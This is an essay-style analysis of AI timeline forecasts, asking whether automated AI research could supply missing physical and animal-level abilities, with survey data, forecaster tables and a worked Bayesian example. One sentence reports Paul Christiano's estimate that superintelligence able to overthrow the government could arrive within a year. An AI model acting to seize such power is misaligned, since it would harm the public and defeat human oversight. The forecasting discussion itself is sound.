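People who expect human-level AI within a few years mostly accept that current systems lack important abilities. They expect AI to find the missing pieces itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the scenario *AI 2027*, put it this way in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026): limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data will "melt away" once AI has taken over AI research. The route has four steps:

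1. Models become as good at AI research as the best people.
2. A company runs a great many copies of them, so that years of progress take months.
3. The copies discover methods that learn from far less data.
4. Developers use those methods to train robots, and whatever else was missing.

Patel (2026) argues for the first two steps in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions in mathematics, but says that the models solved a Millennium problem without that ability and that AI research may need it even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can test the recipe by running it. Patel thinks much of the progress in AI has come from persistence and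 from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, which current models do very well.

AI already does some of the work of AI research and development. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the difference. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, among the tenth of researchers who used AI most, use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. The spending figure is the weakest evidence of the three because it measures the resources used in research rather than the results.

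Patel supports the third step by arguing that good learning algorithms apply widely. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for general text and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models proved useful elsewhere too. Patel therefore expects narrow progress in AI research to produce general progress in AI. He imagines as much improvement in one year as from GPT-3 to GPT-6.

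On this route, a machine could be the best AI researcher in the world while a dog was still better at getting around a house. LeCun's prediction about order might still come true, since automated researchers could produce dog-level AI a few months before human-level AI. But anyone waiting for dog-level AI as an early warning would then have only those few months' notice.

### Where the route could stall

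Experiments in the physical world are slow. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, notes that an AI might test an idea by compiling a program and get detailed error messages within milliseconds, or it might have to pay somebody to order a protein from a laboratory and wait. Quinn notes that many people can picture AI replacing office workers but not how it would master robotics, and thinks they should argue more about how hard each science is.

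Robots are somewhere in between. If one attempt at moving a cup takes five minutes, a single robot working day and night would need nine and a half years to make a million attempts, and a thousand robots would need three and a half days. Speed therefore depends partly on the number of robots, and Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, point out that robots are physical objects, which a company can't copy as it can software. Factories take time to build and need parts from other factories. This limits how quickly robots could change the economy more than it limits research, because a few thousand robots would be enough for experiments and one would be enough to demonstrate a dog's abilities.

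LeCun's own views weaken the objection. He believes a well-designed machine could learn most of its physics by watching. If he is right, machines lack good learning algorithms rather than physical data, and automated researchers would be designing better algorithms. Someone who agrees with Sutton that machines have to learn by acting has more reason to expect a delay.

A more serious worry is that research might require the abilities that models lack. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at AI engineering within a few years. That would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". If Lambert is right, automated engineers would produce much better language models, but capable robots would still require a new idea.

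The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to hand over to AI any task they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work in between. He notes that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart is still at zero. His own group tested AI agents on open-ended research and found them weak in creativity and judgement, though he thinks developers may overcome these weaknesses soon. Programming offers a precedent for his expectation, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies and they still need programmers.

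Cindy Wu argues that much of the difficulty is in choosing what to measure. A system can improve almost any score, but someone has to define one that is worth improving and hard to cheat. Patel replies in his follow-up that researchers already have several such scores, including the loss on text kept out of training and the time a system takes to master a video game it has never seen.

His examples work well for abilities that a computer can test by itself. Physical understanding has been harder to score. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was supposed to rise at impossible events, but it also rose when a ball landed normally on a platform. An automated researcher that relied on this score could spend months improving the wrong thing. Testing whether a robot can clear real tables gives a far more trustworthy score, but the researcher then has to wait for robots again.

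The first step looks much better supported than the third. Claude Opus 5.5 already chooses AI experiments more efficiently than the experts it was compared with, and training a neural network doesn't require a dog's abilities. But people have been looking for decades for a method that learns from as little data as an animal does, and AI's discoveries so far don't settle whether a faster search would find one.

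### What the forecasters think

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. According to van der Weij, 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

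Critics of language models still cite this figure, but whether the majority was right depends on what "current approaches" meant. If it meant bigger networks and more text, they were right that this would not be enough to sustain progress. If it included reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, those methods have since gone much further than most sceptics expected, though nobody has built AGI yet, so the respondents haven't been proved wrong. Their answer gives LeCun little support, because The Decoder describes strong agreement on the role of symbolic intelligence. This means reasoning with explicit rules and symbols, which dogs are not thought to be good at.

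Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. This happened in 2026. An early success doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast, but few people who gave that answer can have expected one within about a year.

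Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, make the boldest of the recent forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

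Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress is about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 by extending recent trends in a straight line or a simple curve. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's figure, the median date moved to February 2027.

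The forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and at 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times. The AI Futures Project's dates have also moved a lot before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. By April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but another surprise could push these dates back again.

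Patel changed his mind at about the same time. Earlier, on the Limitless Podcast, he had given a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2040. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano, a researcher, gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

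Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the debate with Kokotajlo, he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI research would dramatically accelerate itself over the next three years, on a fixed supply of computers and data. In an episode last year called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and argued that clever machines would be only one of many changes the economy needed. His reason for the late date is not that machines lack a dog's abilities. He is quite optimistic about robots, and expects them to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by next year.

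The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates for the narrowest kind of AGI. Its definition covers only jobs that are mainly non-physical. In each of them, AI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the experts' even-odds date to the later 2050s. But the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report.

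Forecasts at the other extreme are for an AI that could keep going without people, which would need to mine, build and repair things. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thinks such an AI is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He bases this on years of writing about self-driving cars and pavement robots.

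| Forecaster | Milestone | Does it require physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Outperforms the best human AI researchers | No | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | Unclear, since they also describe it as automating all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | Matches the best experts in every field | Unclear | By 2030 |
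| Erdil | Full automation | Presumably | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperforms most professionals in non-physical jobs | No | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Cotra | No longer needs people | Yes | Probably within 10 years |
| Lee | No longer needs people | Yes | Median 50 years |
| LeCun, December 2025 | Dog level, or perhaps close to human level | Yes | 5–10 years if research goes well, 20 or more if not |

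The milestones that include physical work don't consistently have later dates, though one would expect them to. LeCun's optimistic case puts something close to human level between 2030 and 2035, well before the panel's median for office work alone. Cotra and Lee give dates decades apart for the same milestone. These forecasters seem to disagree more about how fast research can go than about what machines must learn first.

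### A worked forecast

LeCun's order can still make a large difference to an individual forecast. Let c be a forecaster's credence in the animal-first claim, A the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030 if the claim is true, and B the chance if it is false. The forecast is then

P = cA + (1 − c)B

Suppose two forecasters use the definition that covers only work on a computer, and both put B at 50 per cent. The first is doubtful about robots and gives dog-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving early enough to leave some time before the 2030 deadline. If it does, he gives human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of following by 2030, so A is 10 per cent. The second expects automated research to solve robotics quickly and gives dog-level AI an 80 per cent chance of arriving that early. With the same 50 per cent chance of human-level AI following, A is 40 per cent. These numbers are invented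 for illustration.

| Credence in the animal-first claim | First forecaster (doubtful about robots) | Second forecaster (expects robots soon) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 40% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 75% | 20% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 40% |

Accepting the animal-first claim could change the first forecaster's estimate by up to 40 percentage points, but the second's by at most ten. The second forecaster expects dog-level AI soon, so requiring it first would add little delay. The claim is therefore a reason to expect a long wait only for someone who also believes that dog-level AI is far off.

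The definition of human-level AI matters just as much. If it has to include housework, even a forecaster who rejects LeCun's claim about office work has to use the bottom row. The first forecaster could therefore give 50 per cent under one definition and 10 per cent under another without changing any belief about machines.

New evidence should also change c. Suppose the first forecaster began 2026 with c at 50 per cent and thinks this year's mathematical results were half as likely if the animal-first claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, c falls to one third and the forecast rises from 30 to about 37 per cent. Someone who sees mathematics as a bigger version of chess would say the results were equally likely either way and stay at 30. If a system could edit Patel's videos or plan a wedding but still couldn't find a treat that had rolled behind the sofa, that would be stronger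 evidence against the animal-first claim.
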